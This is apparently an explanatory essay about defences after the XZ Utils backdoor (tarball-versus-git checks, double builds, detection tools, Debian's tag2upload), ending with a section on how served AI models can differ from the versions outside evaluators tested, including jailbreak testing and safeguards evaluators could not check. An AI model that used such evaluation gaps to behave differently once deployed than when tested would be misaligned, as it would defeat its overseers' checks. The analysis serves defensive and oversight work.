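### The dispute among Debian developers

On the evening of the disclosure, Antonio Russo proposed in *Validating tarballs against git repositories* that Debian make these comparisons routine. He usually compared an archive with the tagged source when he packaged something, and had assumed that other packagers had tools for it. He wanted Debian to accept Git tags as a source and eventually prefer them to archives. Packagers would remove all files that upstream had generated, which Debian's own build would recreate, and a tool would compare the cleaned source with the repository. Debian would also disfavour projects without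 version control.

Jover replied within hours that a comparison would not have helped, because generated files always produce "tons of delta". He also pointed out that if Debian cleaned the archives, it might no longer be able to use upstream's signature, which covers only the original file. Upstream projects could instead publish plain snapshots of their repositories, but these would lack the ready-made build scripts.

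Russo answered that he had meant a comparison after cleaning, and that build-to-host.m4 would have been caught either way. If Debian treated the file as generated, it would replace the file with a genuine one, which would remove the backdoor. If Debian treated it as source, the comparison would show that it was missing from the repository. He suggested sorting the files automatically by running Debian's autoreconf helper and leaving every file it changed out of the comparison.

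The argument depends on separating generated files from the rest, and autoreconf would have left both build-to-host.m4 and gettext.m4 unchanged. Jover pointed out that a person would then have had to read these and other files. He also asked how Debian could know which files were generated when upstream was malicious.

The file list for 5.8.1 gives a rough idea of how much a packager would have had to read. If autoreconf had replaced the five m4 files that belong to Libtool and left the eleven that come with gettext, about 3,500 lines would have remained, a small fraction of 80,000. A packager could have checked those lines by machine against gettext's own copies. Jover seems to have been thinking of someone reading the file, which is much harder than comparing it with an original. To make that comparison, though, the packager would first have had to work out which version of gettext Jia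 Tan had used and download it, since Debian's version had no build-to-host.m4. Russo's procedure would have narrowed the search considerably, but wouldn't have found the backdoor by itself.

Jover also doubted that any such check could stop a hostile upstream, which could, for instance, overwhelm packagers with commits. Russo accepted this for projects with a single developer. He had more hope for projects in which several people review each other's commits, and he wanted Debian to build the reviewed code. This is a reasonable aim, but XZ Utils had only two maintainers, one of whom was the attacker. Vincent Bernat added in April that if Debian had been building from Git, the attacker would have put the trigger there too.

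The two sides were closer on a smaller step. Jover suggested that each Debian package record the upstream commit its archive supposedly came from, so that tools could check the claim. Bunk wanted a fully reliable, automatic check that an archive matches a commit and a signed tag. He thought the program would be trivial to write, and that it would be harder to decide where Debian would store the commit identifier and the copy of the repository.

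Bunk was responding to backseat-signed, a tool by a developer known as kpcyrd. In one example, the tool links Debian's archive of the text editor Vim to a tag in Vim's repository. It has to ignore compression, because Debian often recompresses archives. He objected that the output of "git archive" is not stable enough for comparing hashes. For XZ Utils, the tool could have established only that the 5.6.1 archive was not a plain snapshot of the tag, which was equally true of the project's harmless archives.

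### Finding the right commit

Recording the commit matters because a tag is an unreliable reference. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026) found 626,008 cases of a Git tag being moved, and in 68% of them the source files changed. That percentage covers only tags that moved, so it does not show how common such moves are. The study also found 2,407 packages whose source came from a repository where at least one tag had been altered. When the researchers tried to rebuild one of these packages, libv3270, with the package manager Nix, the build failed because the source no longer matched its recorded hash.

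If a package does not identify the commit it was built from, a tool has to infer it. *No Snake Oil* (2026) compared two such tools, macaron and oss-rebuild, on 5,066 Python releases that both had rebuilt. The tools chose the same repository and commit for 96.3% of them. Some disagreements about the repository arose because a project had moved. In one case, the chosen commit came just before the one that raised the version number, so the build produced version 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2. The sample contains only successful rebuilds of packages written purely in Python, so agreement is probably lower elsewhere.

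If packagers running a security check compare an archive with a commit that is slightly too old, they will find differences in the ordinary source code and have to rule out tampering in files that would have matched the correct commit.

### Collin's comparisons

Collin was better placed than any packager to make these comparisons, because he knew the build system and had made many of the archives himself. His check of 5.4.5 before its release compared the contents of every file, including files that only one side had. The same check on 5.6.0 would have exposed the trigger if his gettext was recent enough to supply a genuine build-to-host.m4.

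The wrong permissions had prompted that check. Collin recalls in his notes at Tukaani that Jia Tan would not admit to simply running the wrong command, although admitting it would have been the easiest way to stop the questions.

After the attack, Collin audited Jia Tan's earlier archives, 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, and found nothing malicious. The files in the repository matched those in the archives, except for the generated change log and the translation files, which "make mydist" updates. He confirmed that each release had the same contents in every compression format. He also checked for duplicate files within each archive, because a later copy can overwrite an earlier one when someone unpacks the archive, and found none.

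To check the translations, Collin ran the update step on the tagged source for 5.2.12, 5.4.6 and 5.6.1. The results differed from the archives only in a creation date. He then compiled the translations into their binary form and got files identical to the published ones. For the two older versions, getting identical files with gettext 0.22 or later requires the "--no-redundancy" option.

He could not easily reproduce the PDF manuals, because they contain a timestamp and depend on tool versions. He accepted them because they looked normal and their sizes differed by only a few bytes. This is the weakest part of the audit, although the manuals are not used to build the library.

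The other oddities were harmless: the commit identifiers in the 5.4.4 change log, the permissions in 5.4.5, and the oversized 5.4.4 archive. Jia Tan had made that archive with the default compression level and replaced it before announcing the release.

Collin has since made such audits easier. In a commit from 29 May 2024, he updated the repository's translation files before making the release, so that they would differ less from those in the archive (Collin, 2024). He also changed the build so that it rewrites a translation file only when more than the date would change.

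### Josefsson's attempt to rebuild release archives

To repeat Collin's check, an outsider has to reconstruct the maintainer's tools. In 2025, Josefsson began a project to do this continuously, described in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*. Each release has its own script that rebuilds the archive from the repository, and an automated service runs the scripts regularly so that people notice when one stops working. He wants people to be able to verify today's releases in 2042.

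The project reproduced the archives of Libtasn1 4.20.0, InetUtils 2.6, Libidn2 2.3.8, Libidn 1.43 and GNU SASL 2.2.2. Josefsson had released all five himself and taken care to make them reproducible. He had prepared them with Guix, a package manager that can restore the exact versions of tools it provided at an earlier date.

He then tried XZ 5.8.1 and failed. Its Libtool files carry the version label "2.5.4.1-baa1-dirty", so he first thought Collin had modified Libtool on his own machine. He later learned that Arch Linux ships a Libtool with this label, so he set up an Arch Linux system. But its gettext seemed newer than the one used for the XZ archive, and he did not know how to set up an older version of Arch Linux. He gave up, unsure whether Collin had used Arch Linux at all. He also tried GNU Shepherd 1.0.4 and failed.

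The five successes show that a maintainer who plans for it can publish archives that others can verify, but not how many existing archives an outsider could reproduce. The failure with XZ 5.8.1 is more informative about that, because a careful maintainer released that version a year after the attack, when people had good reason to check it. A list of the tool versions would have saved Josefsson most of the trouble.

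His standard was also stricter than a search for tampering requires. Someone looking for an altered m4 file does not need to reproduce the archive bit for bit. They could have compared the gettext files in 5.8.1 with those in the right gettext release without finding the right version of Libtool.

### Building from both sources

Malka avoids the problem of generated files by comparing the compiled programs. He thinks comparing the sources does not work in practice, because archives so often differ from their repositories for good reasons. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, considers this difference a feature. Projects can make their archives reproducible, as PostgreSQL has done, but each project would have to do this itself.

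He proposes building XZ Utils from the maintainer's archive and again from the snapshot that GitHub generates, then comparing the two copies of liblzma. If the extra files in the archive do only what they should, the copies will be identical. On NixOS, the second build has to wait until Autoconf is available.

Malka tried this with a clean version and got two identical libraries, even though one build used the configure script from the archive and the other used one that NixOS had just generated. Differences that would fill thousands of lines in a source comparison had no effect on the library.

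Malka then tried the backdoored 5.6.1, and the libraries were again identical, because the backdoor was inactive on NixOS. He set RPM_ARCH, the variable the hidden script used to detect an RPM build, and repeated the test. This time the libraries differed. The one from the archive was 258 kilobytes instead of 210, and its list of functions included `_get_cpuid`, the backdoor's entry point.

If NixOS had been running this check in March 2024, it would have raised no alarm. Malka had to know which conditions the backdoor checked for before he could make it appear. He admits in a footnote that the method detects only changes that affect the finished program. The lack of an alarm would have been correct for NixOS's own users, since their library was clean, but it would not have helped Debian or Fedora.

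The same check would have worked much better in Debian's or Fedora's own build systems. Their normal package builds met the script's conditions, so only the library built from the archive would have contained the backdoor. Nobody would have needed to know about the trigger or have the same gettext as Jia Tan. Of the comparisons proposed after the attack, this one seems the most likely to have caught the backdoor in routine use.

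This check requires a distribution to build each package twice. The package must also be reproducible, or the two results will differ even without a backdoor. In 12 of the 17 NixOS snapshots that Malka rebuilt, one or two of the basic tools were not reproducible. The compiler GCC was one of them from 2017 to 2021. The same packages failed repeatedly, so a distribution could exclude them and check the rest.

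The backdoored xz program might also have been running during the second build, and could in theory have altered the result so that the two libraries matched. Malka considers such an attack extremely complex and therefore unlikely. Committing the trigger to the repository would have been a simpler way to evade the check, because both builds would then have contained the backdoor.

### Tools that look for the backdoor itself

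Some tools compare a new release with the previous one, so they work even if the repository is compromised or missing. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that can check both single commits and whole releases. Lily runs the new version for ten minutes on automatically generated inputs and records the types of system calls each input causes. System calls are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.

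Lily runs the same input on the old and new versions of a program. It raises an alarm if the new version makes a combination of system calls that the old version does not make, and that the new version did not make on any input saved from earlier tests. Lily then lists the changed lines of code involved. One test case was the file server vsFTPd. Attackers had replaced its official release with one that gave full control of the machine to anyone whose username contained ":)". The two releases differed by 1,407 lines, and Lily's report listed seven of them.

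The researchers tested 13 programs, with three real backdoors and ten that they had constructed.

| | Single commits | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors found | 90% of 260 runs | 83% of 1,000 runs |
| False alarms on harmless changes | 0.2% of 8,640 runs | 4.3% of 1,000 runs |
| False alarms if new behaviour alone is enough | 10% | 58% |
| False alarms if unusual behaviour alone is enough | 14% | 20% |
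| Backdoors found after an attacker has planted misleading inputs | 54% | 46% |
| The same, in a stricter mode | 90% | 84% |
| False alarms in the stricter mode | 2.5% | 18% |

The planted inputs add the backdoor's behaviour to the saved tests, which makes it look ordinary. The stricter mode discards any saved input on which the old and new versions behave differently. The false-alarm rate for releases depends heavily on the sound library libsndfile, which accounted for 40 of the 43 false alarms.

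XZ Utils was not among the 13 programs, and Lily would probably have missed its backdoor. Building from the commits would have produced a clean library, because the trigger was only in the release archives. To detect the backdoor in a release, Lily would have had to reproduce the conditions under which it acted, and random inputs have practically no chance of producing the attacker's cryptographic signature.

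Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge that cryptographic checks can defeat this kind of testing. They argue that code the test inputs never reach shows up in reports and may attract attention, and suggest that this might explain why the attackers disabled some of XZ Utils' automated testing. But Google's tests built XZ Utils from the repository, so the hidden code would never have appeared in those reports. Unreached code is also too common to be suspicious. In their measurements, the inputs reached on average only about 32% of the lines they were meant to test.

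A tool can check compiled code for a backdoor without activating it. *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu et al., 2025) describes a method that compares the compiled old and new versions and translates every changed function into something like source code. A language model summarises each function and rates how sensitive its behaviour is, for example whether it opens network connections or reads passwords. The ratings for each function combine into a score from 0 to 10. The model then examines the highest-scoring functions and decides whether the update is malicious.

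The test used six open-source programs with three kinds of malware inserted. The best model, GPT5 mini, caught 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

The precision in the test is higher than a distribution would see in practice, because three quarters of the 392 comparisons involved malware. The figures imply about four false alarms on 98 clean updates. A distribution that imported thousands of updates, almost all of them clean, would get a false alarm for roughly one in 25, and nearly all its alarms would be false. The scores may be more useful than the verdict, since an analyst can use them to decide which functions to read first.

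The researchers also tried the method on XZ Utils, comparing the backdoored 5.6.0 with the clean 5.4.7. Both GPT5 and GPT5 mini ranked malicious functions among the top five of the 79 that differed. GPT5 judged the update malicious whether it worked from its own summaries or GPT5 mini's. GPT5 mini judged it malicious when using GPT5's summaries but benign when using its own. GPT5 described one of the hidden functions as "atypical for liblzma". A remark like this would have helped the developers who were trying to explain the Valgrind errors in March 2024. But the test took place after analysts had published detailed accounts of the backdoor, and the models may have learned from them.

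## Building from the repository instead of the archive

A distribution can also build directly from the repository, which removes the need to compare it with the release archive. The distribution chooses a commit, fetches that commit's files with Git and generates everything else with its own tools. For XZ Utils 5.6.1, the build machine would have run autogen.sh on the tagged source and taken the m4 files from the distribution's own copy of gettext. The disguised test files would still have been in the source directory, but the trigger that unpacked them would have been missing, so liblzma would have been built without the backdoor.

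### Who switched

Arch Linux changed its 5.6.1 package to build from Git on 28 March 2024, the day before the public disclosure, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. Haiku, an open-source operating system not based on Linux, switched to GitHub's snapshots of the repository on 30 March. Neither switch removed a working backdoor, because the hidden script acted only in Debian and RPM package builds on Linux.

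Some later adopters still publish a signed archive but leave generated files out of it. In *Reproducible and minimal source-only tarballs*, Josefsson describes how he releases Libntlm, a small authentication library. Alongside the usual archive, he publishes a signed one made from the repository with "git archive", and Debian now builds its Libntlm packages from that one.

He also promotes a remedy for copied macro files. Gnulib, the collection that includes build-to-host.m4, occasionally publishes its whole Git repository as a single file, called a bundle. Josefsson explains in *Independently Reproducible Git Bundles* that some Debian packages clone this bundle during their build and take from it the exact gnulib commit that upstream used. The packager then doesn't have to trust the copies in the release archive.

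### Debian's tag2upload service

A Debian developer traditionally assembles a source package (the upstream archive plus Debian's changes) on their own computer, signs it and uploads it. Nothing forces that package to match the Git repository in which the developer works. The tag2upload service prevents such mismatches by building the package itself. The developer runs git-debpush, which signs a Git tag and pushes it to Debian's GitLab server. According to Debian's *TAG2UPLOAD DESIGN*, the service then verifies the signature, checks that the signer may upload that package, fetches the Git history and any upstream archive Debian already holds, builds and signs the source package, and publishes it with the Git history.

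Debian's wiki says that a fundamental principle of tag2upload is that the source package and the Git view of it are identical. But the repository is Debian's, and a packager can still import an upstream release archive into it. The usual import command, "gbp import-orig", uses the archive's files without warning wherever they differ from upstream's Git. If Debian had imported XZ Utils 5.6.1 this way, its repository would have contained the altered build-to-host.m4, and the source package would have matched it, leaving no mismatch for tag2upload to reject.

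The wiki therefore recommends "gbp import-ref", which merges upstream's Git history directly, and cites the XZ backdoor as the reason. It notes that this advice is controversial within Debian. The service accepts both methods.

Whitton (2026) writes that he and Ian Jackson designed tag2upload in 2019 and already had a solid prototype then. He dates the full launch to February 2026, after a public beta, and blames the wait mostly on political delays. LWN's *Debian's tag2upload considered stable* (2026) quotes his announcement that the beta was over. In it, he put the success rate at about 95% and attributed nearly all failures to packaging inconsistencies that older methods don't detect. The status page, Debian's *tag2upload service* (2026), listed 5,822 successful uploads and 357 failures by 5 October, with 677 of the successes since early September. A later copy of the service's job list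 from Debian (2026) shows that it was still processing uploads on 9 November. tag2upload can't yet handle security updates or packages that are new to Debian.

Whitton is less satisfied with what people put into the service. He writes that few packagers work purely in Git, although the main ideas for doing so are 13 years old. Even newcomers who are used to Git learn Debian's older methods, including archives, because existing contributors teach those.

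Debian has a good reason for using source archives, which Carter describes in *My first tag2upload upload* as the island test. Someone who took every Debian source package to an island without internet access could still rebuild and modify everything. A package that made the build machine fetch a commit from GitHub would fail this test. An archive that Debian makes from the commit passes, so the test justifies self-contained packages but not upstream's archives in particular.

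### What XZ Utils changed in its own releases

Collin still publishes archives with a ready-made configure script, but he has brought their contents closer to the repository's. According to the release notes of XZ Utils (2026), version 5.6.2, the first clean release in the 5.6 series, dropped the PDF manuals and the generated web pages about the library, which people can generate themselves. He also still commits updated translation files before a release, as the change log of XZ Utils (2026) shows for version 5.8.3 in March 2026. In 2024 he said that two translation templates in the archive would still contain a creation date that other people can't reproduce, but that the date could come from Git instead.

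Collin also added a program that generates the data for the ARM64 test files, with instructions for recreating them. He deleted two tests from 2009 because they used small compiled files that were hard to reproduce. He rearranged the CMake build so that it works even if someone deletes the whole test directory first. In the commit message, he explained that people who don't run the tests can delete the directory to make sure that nothing in it affects the build. Deleting it would have removed the payload, but the notes describe this only for CMake, and the attacker used Autotools.

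Since then Collin has also kept a file of SHA-256 hashes for the release archives in the repository. He added the 5.8.2 release in December 2025, about an hour after fixing the version number. If somebody later replaces an archive on a download server, anyone with a copy of the repository can detect the change by comparing hashes. The file would not have exposed Jia Tan, who could have committed the hash of the malicious archive.

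Other changes had less to do with the attack than they appear to. Collin wrote that he removed the ifunc code, which the backdoor had used, because the feature made too little difference to speed to justify the extra code, and he stated in capitals that security was not the reason. James added Valgrind to the project's automated tests in May 2024, but those tests build from the repository, so they would not have found any of the errors that the backdoor caused in 5.6.0.

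### What it costs to build from Git

The most obvious loss is the maintainer's signature on the archive. Lins and colleagues point out that GitHub's generated archives have no cryptographic link to the developer, so anyone who uses them has to trust GitHub. Adrian Bunk noted that many Debian packages already relied on such archives. In the thread on validating archives, he warned that this invites an attacker to tamper with the download, and that the archives' changing hashes make later verification harder.

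Fetching the files with Git avoids much of this because the commit identifier works as a checksum, as a reader commented in LWN's discussion *A backdoor in xz*. A signed tag can then replace the signed archive. Distributions would have lost little by giving up the archive signature for XZ Utils 5.6.1, since it was Jia Tan's.

A generated snapshot may also differ from its commit. A repository can contain a .gitattributes file that makes "git archive" leave out or alter certain files, and Collin added one to XZ Utils in May 2024 to tidy up the snapshots. Debian's tag2upload ignores .gitattributes and does not allow archives that show the file's effects.

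Anyone who builds from the repository has to run the tools that the maintainer used to run for them, and cope with those tools' faults. Collin prepared the 5.8.1 archive with files from gettext 0.23.1 instead of 0.24 to keep it working with old versions of the program "make". A distribution that regenerated those files with gettext 0.24 would have brought the incompatibility back. The release note also gives the gettext version that Josefsson was missing when he tried to rebuild that archive. Since the 5.7 development releases, the CMake build has required gettext's tools for translations and no longer installs ready-made translations.

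Some build tools rely on the repository itself. In a message to the same Debian thread, Stefano Rivera gave the example of setuptools-scm, an add-on for packaging Python programs. It uses Git to get the current version number and the list of data files to install. Debian's source packages don't include Git's own records, so the tool can't get either from them. Packagers can supply the version number by hand, but the list of files is harder. The archive that upstream publishes already contains that list, which gives packagers a reason to go back to the archives they were trying to avoid.

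Git tags can be moved, so a packager who builds from Git should record the commit identifier as well as the tag. One reply to Russo's proposal warned that relying on tags would let an attacker swap the source at any time after the release. Debian's tag2upload publishes each of its signed tags on a public mailing list, even when the upload fails, so deleting a tag leaves a permanent discrepancy between the list and the repository.

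Commit identifiers depend on SHA-1. Josefsson writes that SHA-1 collisions (two different inputs with the same hash) are now affordable, so an unbroken chain of commits "isn't much of a guarantee of anything". Daniel Golle, a developer of OpenWrt, a Linux distribution for routers, thought the danger was smaller in practice, because a collision needs a lot of random padding and a readable code change has few places to put it. His argument is reasonable for source code but weaker for a project like XZ Utils, which routinely includes binary test files full of random-looking data.

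### The full stop in CMakeLists.txt

If the maintainer is hostile, the repository may be no safer than the archive. In XZ Utils itself, Jia Tan's sabotage of the Landlock check got into the public repository on 28 February 2024.

The xz command uses Landlock to restrict itself where the system offers it. The CMake build checks for Landlock by trying to compile a short C program that uses its functions. The stray full stop at the start of a line in that program was a syntax error, so compilation always failed and the build treated Landlock as missing.

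Nothing about the result looked wrong, because programs commonly run without such protection on systems that lack it. Collin defends doing so silently as intentional in the review notes at Tukaani. The commit also had a genuine purpose, since some systems had Landlock's header file but not the system calls, and the release notes for 5.6.1 list a fix for that problem.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* lists Collin as the committer, the person who applied the change, and suggests that either he missed the full stop or Jia Tan forged his name. Collin later found no sign of forged committers in the history, so he probably applied the change himself and missed the full stop, even though he was the one person who read Jia Tan's build code closely. (The timeline places the sabotage in the configure script, but Collin, who repaired it, found it in CMakeLists.txt.) The purpose of the sabotage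 is unclear, since the login server loads liblzma and never runs the xz command.

Two days after the disclosure, Thibaut (2024) used the repair of this check to argue against Golle in *Conclusions from CVE-2024-3094 (libxz disaster)*, on an OpenWrt mailing list. He wrote that nothing is safe if the upstream is hostile. He believed that most packagers never look at commits, and that the attacker could have worked more openly because hardly anyone was watching.

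Jover went further, arguing that keeping upstream's source in Debian's Git repositories makes review harder because merge commits and the like offer many places to hide things. He preferred to keep only Debian's own packaging files there. McVittie disagreed because having the full source in Git lets him trace the history of any file, whether a person wrote it or a tool generated it. He thought it unrealistic to expect a high success rate against hostile upstreams either way, but saw no reason to give up a tool that helps.

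### Forcing the attacker into commits

Golle replied to Thibaut that the attacker had gone to great lengths to keep the trigger out of Git and must have had a reason. Thibaut attributed this to extra caution. Golle is right that building from Git would have stopped the attack as it happened. They disagree about what the attacker would have done next. Golle, who maintains several dozen packages, wanted to be sure that he builds the same commits he reads. He did not claim that Git alone would solve the problem.

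Russ Allbery, the Debian developer who later reviewed tag2upload's security, wrote that Debian should check that a new rule makes the attacker's life harder and doesn't merely burden packagers while the attacker makes one small adjustment. He thought he was mostly convinced that "forcing the attacker into Git commits is a useful partial defense", but wasn't sure this was obviously true.

The Landlock commit supports Allbery's caution, but its full stop could only disable a protection. Unpacking the payload required the trigger's code, which was much more conspicuous. If that code had been committed, it would have been recorded with an author and a date in everyone's copy of the history. The easiest attacks to put in a commit are small deliberate mistakes that look like accidents. Lins and colleagues call these "bugdoors" and expect old build tools and languages like C to leave many opportunities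 for them.

Making code visible in the repository also helps only if someone reviews it. Collin writes in his notes that he never reviewed anything in the repository's .github directory, which holds the instructions for a project's automated builds and tests on GitHub.

### An assessment of mitigations in 2024

Within weeks of the disclosure, Lins and colleagues gathered the published analyses and divided the attack into five stages: building trust, preparation, injecting the backdoor, deployment and exploitation. They then asked which known security measures might have interrupted it. Their only experiment was a small survey of where Debian packages get their source, and they describe their conclusions as preliminary and partly speculative. The table applies their main proposals to the XZ attack.

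| Proposal | Likely effect on the XZ attack |
|---|---|
| A second person approves every change | Collin would have had to approve the test files, but the trigger never passed through the repository |
| New maintainers prove their identity | A greater risk for the attacker, who could still have stolen an identity or bribed somebody |
| A public log links each archive's hash to a version of the source | Rebuilding the archive from that version would have given a different result, if outsiders could have reproduced XZ's archives at all |
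| An automated service makes the release archive | The m4 files would have come from the service's machine instead of Jia Tan's |
| Distributions build from the repository | No trigger |

They also suggest that GitHub mark manually uploaded archives as less trustworthy. Every ordinary XZ Utils release would have carried the mark too, so people would soon have learned to ignore it.

Having an automated service make the archive is the most attractive compromise, because people without Autotools would still get a ready-made configure script. But on GitHub the instructions for that service would be in the .github directory, the one place that Collin never reviewed, and Jia Tan could have changed them in a public commit. A second person would need to read those files.

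Lins and colleagues recommend committing the commands that generate test files instead of the files themselves. Collin has since done much the same for the ARM64 tests.

### Keeping test files out of the compilation

A rule limiting which files each build step may read would apply equally to code from an archive or a commit. In *Build Code is Still Code*, Brent Pappas and Paul Gazzillo tested this idea on the compromised XZ Utils with Foreman, a 177-line Python program. The user lists the build's phases, the command that runs each phase, and the files that phase must not touch. Foreman runs the phases in order, compares every file's last access time before and after each one, and reports any forbidden access.

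The specification for XZ Utils had only one restriction, which barred the compile phase from touching the directory tests/files. Foreman printed two warnings, naming exactly the two files that held the payload. The rule contained nothing specific to the backdoor, and a cautious packager could have written it before the attack.

This is only one case, however, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They wrote the specification by hand, which they consider impractical for large projects, and a mistake in it could hide an attack. They hope to derive such rules automatically from how projects usually arrange their files. Foreman also reports an access only after it has happened. Blocking it would require a sandbox, which the researchers plan to add.

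The hidden script changed the Makefile only during a Debian or RPM package build, so a developer who ran Foreman on an ordinary build would have seen no warning about the compile phase. A distribution would have to run the check in its real build system.

Pappas and Gazzillo left the configure phase unrestricted because it also reads the project's test files, and restricting it would have produced dozens of what they call false alarms. Some of those alarms may have been genuine. The trigger began by searching every file in the source tree for a line with hash signs, so configure read all the test files in the compromised version. This search ran in every build from the malicious archive, even when the hidden script later did nothing. If a clean configure run does not read the test files, restricting that phase would have exposed the backdoor even on a developer's own machine. Running Foreman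 on version 5.6.2 would show whether a clean run reads them.

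## How a served AI model can differ from the one that was evaluated

Distributions that distrust a release archive can build XZ Utils from the commits that reviewers read. People who use a commercial AI model can't do anything similar, because the developer keeps the weights and runs the servers. Outside evaluators are in much the same position. The developer gives them access to a version of the model before release, usually over the internet, and they report on how that version behaves. They learn of most later changes only if the developer tells them.

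### The steps between the test and the user

Training produces a series of checkpoints, and evaluators may not receive the last one. The developer may keep training the model during the tests, sometimes to fix faults that the evaluators have found. Further training can change any of the weights.

Engineers then convert the weights for use, often rounding each number to fewer digits so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. The rounding usually makes little difference, but it can alter behaviour that the tests measured.

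The rest of the served model is software and text around the weights. The filters are often smaller AI models (classifiers) that screen requests and responses, and the routing software also picks one of many servers for each request. Responsibilities vary between companies, but the division is typically something like this:

| Step | What may legitimately change | Who can change it | Would outside evaluators know? |
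|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Any of the weights | Training staff | Only if the developer tells them or gives them the new checkpoint |
| Conversion to lower precision | The exact values of the weights | Engineers who prepare the model for the servers | Rarely |
| System prompt | Tone, rules, the length of answers | Product and safety staff | If the developer publishes it, though they have to trust the published text |
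| Filters | Which requests the model answers | Safety staff | If the user sees a refusal or a notice |
| Routing | Which model answers | Product and infrastructure staff | If the response names the model |
| Settings | Reasoning time, how much of the conversation the model sees | Product staff, and sometimes the user | If the setting is visible |
| Server copies | Hardware and the software that runs the weights | Infrastructure staff and cloud companies | Only if a fault is conspicuous |

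Normally, only further training and conversion change a model's weights. A company can make other changes that give users noticeably different answers and still truthfully state that its weights are the ones evaluators tested.

### Tested versions that the public did not get

In December 2024, OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a reasoning benchmark called ARC-AGI, to test a preview of its model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3 scored 75.7% on a set of puzzles that the foundation keeps partly private, and 87.5% when the model used 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5% that year.

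OpenAI released o3 the following April and confirmed that it was a different model from the preview. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for ARC Prize to rank it.

The drop has several possible causes, and the two sets of scores aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products and added the ability to process images. It offered the public less computation than the preview had used. It also said that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model directly on those puzzles.

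This was a product choice, and OpenAI disclosed it when asked about the released model. ARC Prize then added a notice to its original announcement. Anyone who had read only the December headlines would still have overestimated the product. But for an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities, overestimating is the safer error, and here the tested version was stronger than the released one.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caused more trouble in the same month. Meta had entered a variant, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", on LMArena, a site that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The variant did well, but Meta offered a different model for download. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

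LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking. The Decoder (2025) found that the variant's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The technology site Neowin reported that LMArena ranked the unmodified Maverick below rivals that were months old.

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the variant as experimental. But Meta did not mention that the result did not apply to the model people could download. LMArena later changed its policies to require more of model providers.

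Meta had published Maverick's weights, so LMArena could easily settle the discrepancy by ranking the public model without Meta's help. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own servers, LMArena would have had to trust the company to serve the site and customers the same version.

### Which checkpoint evaluators tested in 2026

Developers now often publish a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company released in June. The two models have the same weights. Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 has some of these lifted and is available only to a small number of vetted partners.

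Anthropic states that all its evaluations used the final checkpoints unless the card specifies otherwise. The main exception is in the testing for biological and chemical weapons. For expert testing, trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests on known biological weapons, Anthropic used an earlier version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. This makes sense because refusals may mask a model's capabilities. According to a footnote, however, Anthropic did not directly compare the two versions, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

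The expectation is reasonable, since both versions came from the same training process. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for helping experts develop novel weapons, but described this judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. The expectation therefore matters more than usual, because the conclusion could be wrong if the final version was slightly more capable than the one the experts tried.

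Anthropic ran some of the relevant tests on the final version, so the assessment does not depend entirely on tests of the earlier one. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with a language-model expert to design ways to protect crops against an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of generalists did better than all three teams that included specialists. Anthropic considers this exercise its strongest single piece of evidence about novel weapons.

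Anthropic ran most of the evaluations internally. Its outside evaluators tested different versions of the model, some trained against giving harmful answers and some not. An evaluator who receives a version without that training can learn a lot about what the weights can do, but needs other tests to know how the public version responds to a dangerous request.

A model can also change after release without changing its name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with older models and warns that the older models' scores may come from later versions than those OpenAI evaluated at launch. Someone who repeats a launch test a few months later may therefore be testing a different version. If the score differs, they can't draw any conclusion about the original test until they know whether the developer changed the model.

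### Safeguards around the model

OpenAI ran Astra's main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, such as the classifiers in its products, because it wanted the model's own behaviour to meet its standard even if those safeguards failed. The jailbreak tests, which check whether a model can be tricked into giving harmful help, also ran without the production safeguards. Customers should therefore find it harder to get harmful answers than the tests suggest, provided the safeguards work as intended on the servers.

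A served model's behaviour can depend on who is using it. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. An outside evaluator who spends days asking for help with cyberattacks may look like such a user. Unless OpenAI exempts the evaluator's account, the evaluator could be testing a stricter model than ordinary customers get.

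A served model may also have a different system prompt from the one used in evaluation. Anthropic found that its new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and dealt with most of these problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. Companies that build other products on the same model write their own system prompts, so their users may not benefit from the update.

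Outside evaluators do not always get to test a model's final safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that its own testers had confirmed the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But AISI could not properly test that configuration.

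OpenAI may well have been right that the fix worked, but AISI knew its tests no longer covered the safeguards that users would encounter. Transformer argued that the public had only OpenAI's word, which it considered unacceptable for models that pose real risks to national security. Fixing weaknesses late is still better than leaving them in place to keep the served version the same as the tested one, but AISI needed time to test again after the fix.

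### When another model answers

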